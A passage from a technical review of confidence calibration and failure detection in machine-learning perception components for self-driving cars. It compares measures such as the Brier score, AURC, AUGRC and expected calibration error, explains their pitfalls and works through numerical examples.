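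Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, found the same difficulty with forecasts of continuous quantities. Their simulation drew a "current state" from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state and forecast the second distribution. A climatological forecaster ignored the state and always forecast the outcome's long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2.

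The standard calibration check calculates what fraction of the forecast distribution lies below each outcome. Over many forecasts, these fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 10,000 rounds, the ideal and climatological forecasters both passed, as did two others whose individual forecasts were biased. But the ideal forecaster's central 90% interval was 3.3 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's was 4.7. A network that estimated the distance to a pedestrian by reporting the long-run distribution of all such distances would also pass.

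One approach to evaluating forecasts is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which means ruling out forecasts that are not calibrated and ranking the rest by sharpness. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, for example in narrow intervals or probabilities near 0 and 1, and it does not depend on the outcomes.

Checking calibration before sharpness changes the choice between A and B. One way to measure the sharpness of a probability p is p(1 − p), the variance it implies for the outcome, where smaller is sharper. The average is 0.0099 for B, 0.0329 for A and 0.0466 for the restated B. B is the sharpest, but its certainty is unfounded, so the calibration condition excludes it. The rule then selects A because it is sharper than the restated B. For a calibrated component this average equals the Brier score, so the rule and the Brier score rank calibrated components identically.

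The rule answers the charge of triviality by limiting calibration's role, but it does not prove that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the best possible one. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that it is. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) reports difficulty finding natural examples where this holds under the standard check, and leaves open which stricter definition of calibration would suffice. Bröcker proved a narrower result, that among all forecasts computable from a given score, the recalibrated score has the best expected value under any strictly proper scoring rule.

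That still leaves out any information the score has already lost. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of input. The event happens in 90% of cases of one kind and 10% of the other. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while a score of 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second would have a Brier score of 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes from information that is in the input but not in the constant score. Recalibration cannot recover that information, because it can only change 0.5 to another constant. B's developers have the same problem, and would have to change the network or compute a different score from it.

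Forecasters can gain calibration without giving up resolution, however. *Calibeating* describes an online procedure that converts any stream of forecasts into a new one whose Brier score is lower by at least the old forecasts' calibration error, apart from small error terms. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) informally describes this as gaining calibration without sacrificing expertise. The procedure learns from past outcomes, which limits its use in a car because nobody labels the frames during driving. Even the constant base rate is harder to report on the road than the objection assumes, because keeping it calibrated in fog would require knowing the accuracy in fog.

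### Better scores with worse calibration

A strictly proper score gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate, but it is a sum of terms, so an improvement in one can outweigh a deterioration in another. Another example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado shows this with two classifiers that each report either 0.25 or 0.75, with all four combinations equally common. The event never happens when both report 0.25, always happens when both report 0.75, and happens half the time when they disagree. Each classifier is perfectly calibrated on its own, with a Brier score of 0.1875.

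Averaging the two scores improves the Brier score to 0.156, because resolution doubles from 0.0625 to 0.125 while reliability worsens only from 0 to 0.031. The averaged scores are no longer calibrated, since the event never happens when the average is 0.25 and always happens when it is 0.75. An engineer who checked only the Brier score would miss this loss of calibration.

The average in that example is underconfident, which is the safer direction, but an overconfident component can also have a better Brier score than a calibrated one. If A reported 0.8 instead of 0.6 on its 100 difficult frames, its Brier score would rise to 0.0369, still well below the 0.0466 of the perfectly calibrated restated B. Its reliability term would be 0.004, more than twice that of the original B. The rest of the car would be using a confidence that implies 20 errors on those 100 frames, when A would make 40.

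*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) therefore allows the Brier score only for comparing calibration. Even these comparisons are valid only if resolution stays the same, as it does when an engineer compares one component before and after a recalibration that still gives different scores to outputs that had different scores before.

The mixture also affects training, because developers often keep the version of a network with the lowest loss on held-out data. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split this loss into two parts while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The calibration part and the remainder, which falls as resolution rises, reached their minimums at different times, so the version with the lowest total loss had the lowest value of neither part. This is probably because the training loss pushes the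 network towards higher confidence, which makes it overconfident on new images while its ability to tell classes apart is still improving.

Berta and colleagues instead chose the version with the lowest loss after recalibration, then recalibrated it. Across two network designs and three image datasets, this generally gave a lower test loss than choosing by the ordinary loss and recalibrating afterwards. The results were noisier on small or easy tabular datasets.

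The more dangerous of two forecasts can have the better Brier score. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) discusses an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%, because 0 is closer to the true probability. Suppose the event is a pedestrian in the road and a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, so the car should react when the probability is above 1%. With the forecast of 0, the car ignores the pedestrian, and the average loss is equivalent to 9.9 false alarms. With the forecast of 25%, the car reacts, and the average loss is 0.9. The log score ranks the two forecasts in the opposite order, because a forecast of 0 for a possible event has an infinite expected loss.

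## Calibrated probabilities or a good ranking: what safety logic needs

A fallback with a single threshold only checks whether a confidence score is above or below the threshold. This suggests an objection to requiring calibration. If right outputs score higher than wrong ones, an engineer can put the threshold between them, even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities.

### Why a ranking can be enough

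Selective prediction means accepting an output only when its score s is at least a threshold t. Suppose an engineer replaces every score s with f(s) and the threshold with f(t), where f is strictly increasing. Then f(s) ≥ f(t) exactly when s ≥ t, so the car accepts the same outputs and makes the same errors. For example, squaring detector A's scores turns 0.99 and 0.6 into 0.98 and 0.36. The detector is now badly miscalibrated, because it is right on 60% of the frames it scores at 0.36, but a threshold of 0.81 accepts the same 900 frames as 0.9 did on the original scores.

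Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that confidence scores used only to separate higher from lower confidence must rank outputs well but need not be calibrated. An engineer can use labelled validation data to set a threshold that meets a practical requirement, such as at most 5% errors among the accepted outputs. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with an algorithm that accepts as many outputs as possible while limiting the chance that the error rate exceeds a target. With a target of 15%, any excess over the target was negligible on new test images from the same source. They doubt that a practitioner could get a comparable guarantee from knowing that a network's calibration error is 0.11.

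### Measuring a ranking

A ranking is usually shown as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system accepts, selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and each threshold gives one point on the curve. At a threshold of 0.9, A has 90% coverage and 1% selective risk. At 0.5, it accepts everything and the risk is 4.9%. B's curve has only this second point because all its scores are the same.

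*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares the curve with that of a perfect ranking, which puts every correct output ahead of every wrong one. With A's accuracy, a perfect ranking could reach 95.1% coverage without an error.

Two numbers often summarise ranking quality. The AUROC for failure detection is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. It is 0.88 for A and 0.5 for B. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. It is 0.012 for A and 0.049 for B.

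Jaeger and colleagues object to AUROC because it doesn't account for how many errors the classifier makes. Many confidence methods change how the network trains, which changes which images it gets wrong. A method that added easily detected mistakes could raise AUROC while making the classifier worse. They give a real example comparing ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. ConfidNet had the better AUROC on CIFAR-100, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate and had the better AURC (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better). They therefore recommend AURC as the main metric.

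Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a fault in AURC too. An error with a very high score is among the accepted outputs at every coverage, and at low coverage it makes up a larger share of them. Among 1,000 outputs, an error at the top of the ranking adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one in the middle. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a worse AUROC, because the other method made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

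Their replacement, the area under the generalised risk coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the accepted errors by all outputs instead of by the accepted ones. An error at the top then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. For a classifier with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

AUGRC is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, averaged over all coverages. It is 0.7% for A and 2.45% for B. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

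A safety engineer might still want confident errors to count heavily, since they are the hardest to catch with a threshold. But once the threshold is fixed, the monitor's performance depends on one point of the curve, so neither area measures it. Traub and colleagues keep selective risk for evaluating performance at that point.

Rounding can also erase part of a ranking. In one image classifier that Jaeger and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of the highest scores to exactly 1, so they tied. AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic. The rounding changes each score by less than one part in ten million, so a calibration test would not detect it.

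### Comparing methods by the errors they leave

An early benchmark by Henne and colleagues already judged uncertainty methods by what remains after thresholding. Their remaining error rate is the quantity that AUGRC averages. They compared five methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs:

- plain softmax scores;
- Monte Carlo dropout, with 100 predictions per image;
- deep ensembles, which average the scores of several separately trained networks, in this case seven;
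- learned confidence, a second output trained alongside the class scores (during training, a low value mixes the true answer into the prediction but adds a penalty to the loss);
- evidential deep learning, which predicts a distribution over the class probabilities instead of one set of probabilities.

They plotted the remaining accuracy rate against the remaining error rate for each method at thresholds from 0 to 1. Ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. On the digits, ensembles could reduce the remaining error from 0.3% to less than 0.1% while accepting only slightly fewer correct answers. Plain softmax did surprisingly well on the traffic signs, but the other methods could reach a lower remaining error.

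The benchmark also supports the case for ranking. The ensembles were the best calibrated, but learned confidence came second on CIFAR-10 even though it often gave low scores to correct answers. It beat Monte Carlo dropout, whose higher scores were well calibrated. However, learned confidence ran on a deeper network than the other methods because it worked better there, so part of its advantage may come from the network. Evidential learning performed too poorly on the traffic signs to be included, and none of the tests changed the conditions between training and use.

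Later work confirmed only part of this ranking. Jaeger and colleagues tested the same learned-confidence method on more datasets. Its AURC was slightly better than plain softmax's on CIFAR-10 (0.0052 against 0.0056) but worse on CIFAR-100 (0.091 against 0.070), and on microscope images of tissue it was more than three times as high as softmax's. No method in their study beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of conditions. They did not test deep ensembles, but Rabanser and Papernot did, and found that ensembles of five networks came closest to a perfect ranking on CIFAR-100.

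### What calibration does to the ranking

Recalibrating a trained network rarely improves its ranking. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if a recalibration map preserves the order of the scores, the set of accepted inputs at any given coverage stays the same. A map that assigns one value to a whole bin of scores makes the ranking worse because it creates ties.

Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one constant, can slightly change how the network ranks inputs by confidence. Suppose an 11-class network gives one image a top logit 4 above each of its ten rivals, and another image a top logit 1.5 above a single rival, with the rest far below. Their confidence scores are 0.85 and 0.82. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the scores to 0.42 and 0.68, so the second image now ranks higher. In practice the effect is small. On three networks, temperature scaling improved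 calibration but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged.

Calibrating a network during training can make its confidence worse at separating right outputs from wrong ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested several popular methods in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), including label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target slightly below 1 for the true class. On a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819 and raised AURC from 0.0099 to 0.0245. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods often reduce overconfidence by matching average confidence to accuracy, which can leave right and wrong outputs less separated. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports the same problem with many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

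But the harm from label smoothing depends on the threshold. Zhu and colleagues also measured the share of wrong outputs that pass a threshold accepting 95% of the right ones, which was 45.0% without label smoothing and 44.8% with it. A monitor using that threshold would have performed no worse with label smoothing, despite the much worse AUROC.

Calibration and ranking are also less independent under multicalibration, a stricter definition that requires scores to be calibrated within many subgroups of inputs, not just overall. The version of B that always reports 0.951 would fail if, for example, it was right on only 60% of rainy frames. According to Rabanser and Papernot, if a second model can predict a network's errors better than the network's own confidence does, the network is not multicalibrated and its ranking can be improved.

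### Decisions that use the value of the score

The argument for ranking assumes that the engineer can reset the threshold after changing the scores. But many parts of a car use the score in arithmetic rather than comparing it with a threshold, so an increasing transformation can change the decision even though it preserves the ranking.

If the prior odds are even and the sensors' errors are independent, fusion multiplies the odds from different sensors. For one object, the camera outputs a probability of 0.9 and the radar 0.5, which gives fused odds of 9 to 1. For another, they output 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 6 to 1. Halving the camera's log-odds preserves the camera's ranking of the objects, but the fused odds become 3 to 1 and 4.9 to 1, so the second object ranks higher after fusion.

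Calibration errors compound when a tracker combines evidence over time. If a detector reports 0.6 for the same shadow in ten frames, and the tracker treats the frames as independent, it multiplies ten odds of 1.5 to 1 together and gets 58 to 1, a probability of 0.98. If only half of such detections are real, the frames contain no evidence and the probability should have stayed at 0.5. A fallback that applied a 0.9 threshold to single frames would never have accepted the detection.

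Whether safety logic needs calibrated scores is more debatable when costs change at run time. The best probability threshold, 1/(1 + λ), changes with the cost ratio λ. If λ takes only a few values, an engineer can use measured errors to tune a score threshold for each, without calibrated scores. But each tuned threshold is the score at which the real frequency equals 1/(1 + λ). A table of thresholds for every λ therefore gives the real frequency for every score, which makes it a recalibration map. The same applies when a supplier sells one component to several users with different costs.

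Numerical risk budgets also need calibrated probabilities. A safety engineer might add up 1 − p over all accepted outputs to predict the number of errors. For B, the prediction would be about a fifth of the real number.

### Calibration at one point

Even a fixed threshold depends on more than the ranking. Suppose that, in fog, A ranks 1,000 frames as before and gets the same ones right, but scores the 100 difficult frames at 0.92 instead of 0.6. Its AUROC is still 0.88, but a threshold of 0.9 now accepts every frame, so 49 errors get through instead of 9.

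The engineer who tuned the threshold relied on a link between a score and an error rate, and that link has to hold in use. This is calibration at one point instead of over the whole range. In an experiment by Jaeger and colleagues, the error rate began to exceed its 15% limit when they corrupted the images. A fully calibrated score can drift in the same way, so this result doesn't favour calibration over a tuned threshold. A good AUROC is therefore not enough evidence that either will remain reliable in use.

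The dispute therefore has different answers for different uses of the score:

| Use of the score | What the system calculates | What must hold in use |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | Whether s ≥ t | Scores separate right from wrong outputs at t, and the error rate above t stays as measured |
| Changing costs, or several users | Whether p ≥ 1/(1 + λ), for many λ | Calibration over the range of thresholds, plus discrimination |
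| Fusion across sensors or frames | Product of odds | Calibration, plus a correct account of how errors depend on each other |
| Risk budget | Sum of 1 − p | Average confidence equals accuracy over the outputs counted |

### Calibration for a given set of decisions

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turned this dependence on use into a definition. Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from taking action a when the true class is y, and let δ be a rule that picks an action from the predicted probabilities p. The predictions are decision calibrated for a set of losses if

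E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p))]

for every loss in the set and every rule that is optimal for some loss in the set. Here Y is the real class and Ŷ is a class drawn from the predicted probabilities. The left side is the loss that a user would calculate in advance, and the right side is the loss that actually occurs.

The definition guarantees that acting on the predictions as if they were true is at least as good as following any other rule in the set, and that the user knows the average loss beforehand.

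A fallback fits this scheme if a correct output has a loss of 0, a wrong output a loss of 1, and a switch to the fallback a loss of β. The car should then accept an output when its confidence score is at least 1 − β. Zhao and colleagues proved that a component is decision calibrated for all β between 0 and 1 exactly when its scores are calibrated in the ordinary sense. For a single β, the equation requires only that the average confidence of the accepted outputs equal their accuracy, which is a much weaker condition.

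Ordinary calibration is too weak for other decisions because it covers only the top class. Suppose a network reports 0.80 for clear road, 0.19 for a plastic bag and 0.01 for a pedestrian, and the real frequencies are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Its top score is calibrated, but a car that brakes when the reported probability of a pedestrian exceeds 5% would drive on. Calibrating every combination of class probabilities would prevent this, but the data required grows exponentially with the number of classes.

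Zhao and colleagues avoid this by limiting the number of actions, for example to three for a car that can continue, slow down or stop. Their algorithm finds the decision rule under which predicted and real class frequencies differ most, then shifts the predictions for the inputs assigned to each action by their average difference. It repeats this until the largest difference is small enough. The data required grows only polynomially with the number of actions and classes.

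Tests of the decision calibration algorithm used 500 random loss functions on images of skin lesions in seven classes. About five rounds of the algorithm substantially reduced the gap between predicted and actual loss, but reduced the actual loss only slightly. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, a set of photographs in up to 1,000 classes. Decision calibration may therefore be more useful to a safety engineer for estimating risk than for reducing it. Like ordinary calibration, it does not replace discrimination, because a model that always predicts the base rates also satisfies it.

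Decision calibration is also hard to check. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that checking it requires little data but is computationally inefficient, even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues' software searches a smoothed version of the problem, so it may miss the worst decision rule.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies regret for predictions of a single yes-or-no event, meaning how much a user could gain in hindsight by consistently replacing one action with another. The paper proves that no measure can both bound this regret for every user who acts on the exact score and be estimated reliably from data. If every score in a test set is different, each one can be matched in hindsight to its own outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated component appears to cause regret, however large the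 test set.

They solve this by having users round the score to a grid before acting on it. They define a calibration measure such that regret is at most four times its value. The error in estimating this measure shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of test cases. An earlier measure, the cutoff calibration error, can be estimated about as well, but it covers only replacements that follow the order of the scores. In their experiments, it stopped tracking regret when the best replacement did not.

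The guarantee is weak for rare, severe hazards because it puts all outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier case, 1,000 boxes had a score of 0.005, and 30 of them contained real objects. With λ = 99, discarding all the boxes gives a loss 2,000 units higher than keeping them, or 2 units per box. If a miss counts as 1 on the scale, that is a regret of only 0.02. A component could meet a limit of 0.03 while the car ignored all 30 objects. The limit would have to be much lower, which requires a smaller estimation error, and halving that error takes about four times as many labelled cases.

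## How calibration error is measured and what the measures miss

Most test reports give the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the bars of a reliability diagram and its diagonal. Few state the regret that a component's scores would cause. ECE is a single number that is easy to calculate and to put a limit on, but a component can meet a strict limit and still have scores that are badly wrong where safety logic relies on them.

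### Calculating ECE

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the component on N labelled cases, and record each score and whether the output was right.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, often 10 or 15, and sort the outputs into these bins by score.
3. In each bin b, calculate the average confidence conf_b and the share of right outputs acc_b.
4. Weight each gap by the share of outputs in its bin, n_b/N, and add up the results:

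ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |acc_b − conf_b|

For example, suppose a detector proposes 1,000 boxes, and a box is right if it contains a pedestrian. With five bins, the table might look like this:

| Scores | Boxes | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 50 | 0.10 | 7 (14%) | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 50 | 0.30 | 15 (30%) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 46 (46%) | 0.04 | 0.004 |
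| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 120 (60%) | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 540 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.030 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.056, so the scores are off by 5.6 percentage points on average.

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major metrics, many of them variants of ECE. The main ones change how the evaluator groups the outputs or combines the gaps:

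| Measure | Calculation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum calibration error | The largest gap in any bin (0.10 in the example) | Very sensitive to bins with few outputs |
| Class-wise error | ECE for each class's probability separately, then the average over classes | With many classes, large numbers of tiny probabilities dilute the average |
| Equal-mass ECE | Bin edges chosen so that every bin holds the same number of outputs | Bins are wide where scores are sparse |
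| Debiased error | Squared gaps, minus the part expected from chance | Can be slightly negative |
| Kernel-based error | A smooth accuracy curve from weighted averages of nearby outcomes, instead of bins | Depends on how wide the averaging is |
| Smooth calibration error | The largest average of w(p)(y − p), where y is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, over weights w that change only gradually with the score p | Can miss errors at a hard threshold |

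### Bins and sample size

The number and placement of bins affect the result. Suppose half of a component's outputs have confidence 0.79 and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.81 and are right 85% of the time. With ten bins, an edge at 0.8 separates the two groups, so ECE is 0.04. With eight or twelve bins, both groups fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so ECE is 0.

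Binning can hide calibration error because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. This is more dangerous at high scores. If half the outputs between 0.9 and 1 score 0.91 and are right 93% of the time, and the other half score 0.99 and are right 97% of the time, the bin shows no gap between average score and accuracy, even though the outputs scored 0.99 are wrong three times as often as their score implies.

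Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, for any set of bins, if the scores vary continuously, some distribution of outcomes gives a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. They also measured the calibration error of a recalibrated network on ImageNet. The estimate was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as high.

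Finer bins contain fewer outputs, so chance produces larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated component produces 200 outputs, all scored close to 0.8, and they are split into ten bins of 20, the accuracy in each bin will differ from 0.8 by about 0.07 on average. ECE averages the absolute gaps, which cannot cancel between bins, so it will also be about 0.07 instead of 0. With 2,000 outputs in the same ten bins, it would still be about 0.02. Published ECE values are therefore hard to compare if they come from test sets of different sizes.

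The debiased estimator corrects for this by subtracting acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1) from each squared gap. In a bin of 20 outputs with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.7, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.011, so a gap of ten percentage points in a bin this small is not evidence of miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues proved that the amount of data this estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the amount the uncorrected estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of bins.

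*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) compared estimators on simulated outputs with known calibration error, using scores modelled on those of real image classifiers. Equal-mass bins were consistently less biased than equal-width bins, because accurate networks give most outputs a score near 1 and equal-width bins put nearly all of them together. The least biased method overall was a sweep that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. However, the simulation favoured the sweep because accuracy rose with the score in every simulated component. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated components. A kernel estimator had by far the largest bias on the scores modelled on real classifiers.

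In the simulations, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 samples, only a miscalibration above 10% was reliably detectable.

Bairaktari and colleagues' rule is to set the number of bins to roughly the cube root of the number of test cases, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 100 for a million. This number balances the error from rounding scores against the error from chance, but halving the total error then takes eight times as much data.

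### Errors that barely affect the average

Standard ECE measures only the top class, so it is 0 for the earlier network, which gave a pedestrian a probability of 0.01 when the real probability was 0.10. The class-wise error is 0.06, the average of the gaps for the three classes: 0 for clear road, 0.09 for the plastic bag and 0.09 for the pedestrian. Kumar and colleagues define a version with a weight for each class, so an engineer could give the pedestrian class most of the weight.

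Even for a single class, the many ordinary cases can outweigh a few dangerous ones in ECE. Suppose a component scores 9,800 outputs at 0.95 and is right on 95% of them. It scores another 200 at 0.999 but is right on only 90% of those. At that confidence, we would expect 0.2 errors among the 200 outputs, but the component makes 20. Because this group is only 2% of the test set, ECE is 0.02 × 0.099, or about 0.002.

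The maximum calibration error would be 0.099 if the 200 outputs had their own bin. With ten equal-width bins, they share one with the other 9,800, so the maximum is also 0.002. To check the tail, an evaluator has to give it a separate bin in advance and collect enough cases to fill it. Lane suggests that the maximum may suit safety-critical applications best, but warns that it can mislead on small test sets. If a wrong output with a score of 0.6 is alone in its bin, the maximum is at least 0.6.

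ECE also measures differences rather than ratios. If a component assigns a probability of 0.1% to events that happen 1% of the time, the gap is only 0.009, although the real risk is ten times the stated one. Similarly, a component that is right 99.5% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.005, even though its scores imply that it never fails.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

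An overconfident component and an underconfident one can have the same ECE but opposite effects on a car. Suppose one always reports 0.95 and is right 90% of the time, while the other always reports 0.90 and is right 95% of the time. Both have an ECE of 0.05. If a fallback triggers below 0.93, the overconfident component never triggers it, so 100 errors get through in 1,000 frames, twice the 50 expected from its scores. The underconfident component triggers it on every frame, including the 950 it got right, which makes the system less available.

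A signed measure shows whether a component is overconfident or underconfident overall. The expected signed calibration error sums (n_b/N)(acc_b − conf_b) over the bins without taking absolute values. For the detector in the first table it is −0.052, where the minus sign indicates overconfidence. Its magnitude is slightly smaller than the ECE of 0.056 because the detector is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. A signed measure is a poor replacement for ECE, since large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. An engineer can avoid this by summing the two directions separately. The overconfident bins contribute 0.054 and the underconfident bin 0.002, so a safety limit could apply to the first figure and an availability limit to the second.

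Whether overconfidence or underconfidence is dangerous depends on how the car uses the score. In the same table, the lowest bin is underconfident because 14% of its boxes contain pedestrians, rather than the 10% expected from their scores. Underconfidence is dangerous if the car discards boxes scored below 0.2, because it will discard seven pedestrians instead of the expected five.

### Calibration within groups

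Calibration error is an average over the whole test population. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of a disease predictor that is miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. These patients make up so little of the data that they hardly change the overall error.

A detector can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated in both dry and rainy weather. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of 1,000 frames and is right on 740 of 800 dry frames and 160 of 200 rainy ones. It is right on 90% overall, so its expected calibration error is 0. But it is wrong on 20% of the rainy frames, twice the 10% implied by its confidence, and on only 7.5% of the dry ones.

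Checking each condition separately may not be enough either. Suppose a low sun dazzles the camera when the car drives east in the morning or west in the evening. All scores are again 0.9, and there are 250 frames for each combination:

| Share of right outputs | Driving east | Driving west | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| Evening | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| Both times | 90% | 90% | 90% |

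The detector is calibrated over all morning drives, all evening drives, all eastbound drives and all westbound drives. But it is miscalibrated for each of the four combinations of time and direction. When it faces the sun, its error rate is 18% instead of the 10% its confidence implies.

Calibration error can also be measured within each predicted class. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives an example where the usual ECE is 0, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy within predicted classes is 0.4. A network could produce these figures if it predicted "cyclist" and "pedestrian" equally often, always with a confidence of 0.6, but was right on 20% of its "cyclist" outputs and 100% of its "pedestrian" outputs.

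Multicalibration addresses all these cases. For a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap, the condition is

P(correct | confidence = p, input in group G) = p, for every p and every G in the collection.

The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, so an engineer who does not think of the sun's direction may never find the problem. Adding groups quickly reduces the number of test outputs in each. Four kinds of weather, three distance ranges, five classes and ten bins make 600 combinations, so a test set of 12,000 outputs would provide an average of 20 for each. At scores near 0.8, chance alone would then produce gaps of about 0.07.

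Lane describes a measure that groups outputs by score and by how far each input is from its ten nearest neighbours in the data, without needing a list of conditions. Scores tend to be too high for isolated inputs and too low for inputs with many close neighbours, and these errors can cancel in ordinary ECE. The measure requires the network's internal features, which a supplier may not provide.

### What test data can establish

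Continuous scores rarely repeat in a test set, so the data cannot rule out that true accuracy jumps up and down between neighbouring scores.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) showed in *Distribution-free binary classification* that no recalibration method whose output covers a continuous range can guarantee calibration for every possible distribution, even with unlimited data. Temperature scaling therefore cannot have such a guarantee, but a method that gives every output in a bin the same score can, because the test data then contain many outcomes for each score.

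The squared version of expected calibration error (ECE) averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that if the possible scores include an interval around some value c, then for any estimator of this quantity there is a distribution that makes its average result wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2. Collecting more data does not lower this bound, which is 0.125 for c = 0.5.

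Evaluators therefore have to assume that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes gradually with the score. Chatterjee and Barber use this assumption in rankECE, a measure without bins. The evaluator sorts the outputs by score, calculates y − p for each, multiplies each value by the next one in the order, and averages the products. For a calibrated component, the products average 0. If a component is overconfident by 0.05 everywhere, they average about 0.0025, the square of the gap. On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared ECE and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of outputs and V is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls across the range of scores.

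*V-ECE* (2026) shows that estimating the ordinary ECE can be easier than estimating the accuracy at each score. Its estimator is exact on average if a separately fitted recalibration map correctly identifies where the component is overconfident or underconfident, even if the map gets the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy wrong. If the map mistakes overconfidence for underconfidence at some score, or the reverse, the resulting error in the estimate is proportional to the gap at that score.

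### Tests for calibration

A statistical test checks only whether chance could explain the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is common in medicine, adds up n_b(acc_b − conf_b)²/(conf_b(1 − conf_b)) over all bins. For the detector in the first table, the sum is 42.6. A calibrated component would exceed 7.8 only about 5% of the time, so the test rejects calibration. With a tenth as many boxes and the same percentages, the sum would be 4.3 and the detector would pass, although its ECE would still be 0.056. A pass may only mean that the test set was small. With enough data, almost every real component fails, because none is exactly calibrated.

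RankECE also provides a test whose false-alarm rate holds for any sample size. For 10,000 outputs scored close to 0.95 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the rejection limit is about 0.0021. A uniformly overconfident component would reach this limit only when the gap between its confidence and accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points, which means it made almost twice as many errors as stated. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy would reveal a uniform gap at about half a point, but rankECE can also detect gaps that cancel in the overall average.

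### Distance from calibration

ECE can also change sharply when scores barely change. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a component that is right 75% of the time and always reports 0.75, so its ECE is 0. If it instead reports 0.74 whenever it is right and 0.76 whenever it is wrong, each score moves by only 0.01, but ECE rises to 0.385.

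*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes a measure that avoids such jumps. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the component perfectly calibrated. In this example it is at most 0.01, because moving every score back to 0.75 is enough.

The jump in ECE is a useful warning for a safety engineer, however, because a fallback that accepts scores of 0.75 or more would now accept every wrong output and reject every right one. Rossellini and colleagues therefore say that the distance is testable, because evaluators can estimate it from data, but not actionable, because a small distance does not guarantee good decisions, whereas ECE is actionable but not testable.

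*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the calibration distance exactly is NP-hard, and that the number of samples needed to estimate it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs. The number of possible camera images is practically unlimited, so evaluators have to use approximations such as the smooth calibration error.

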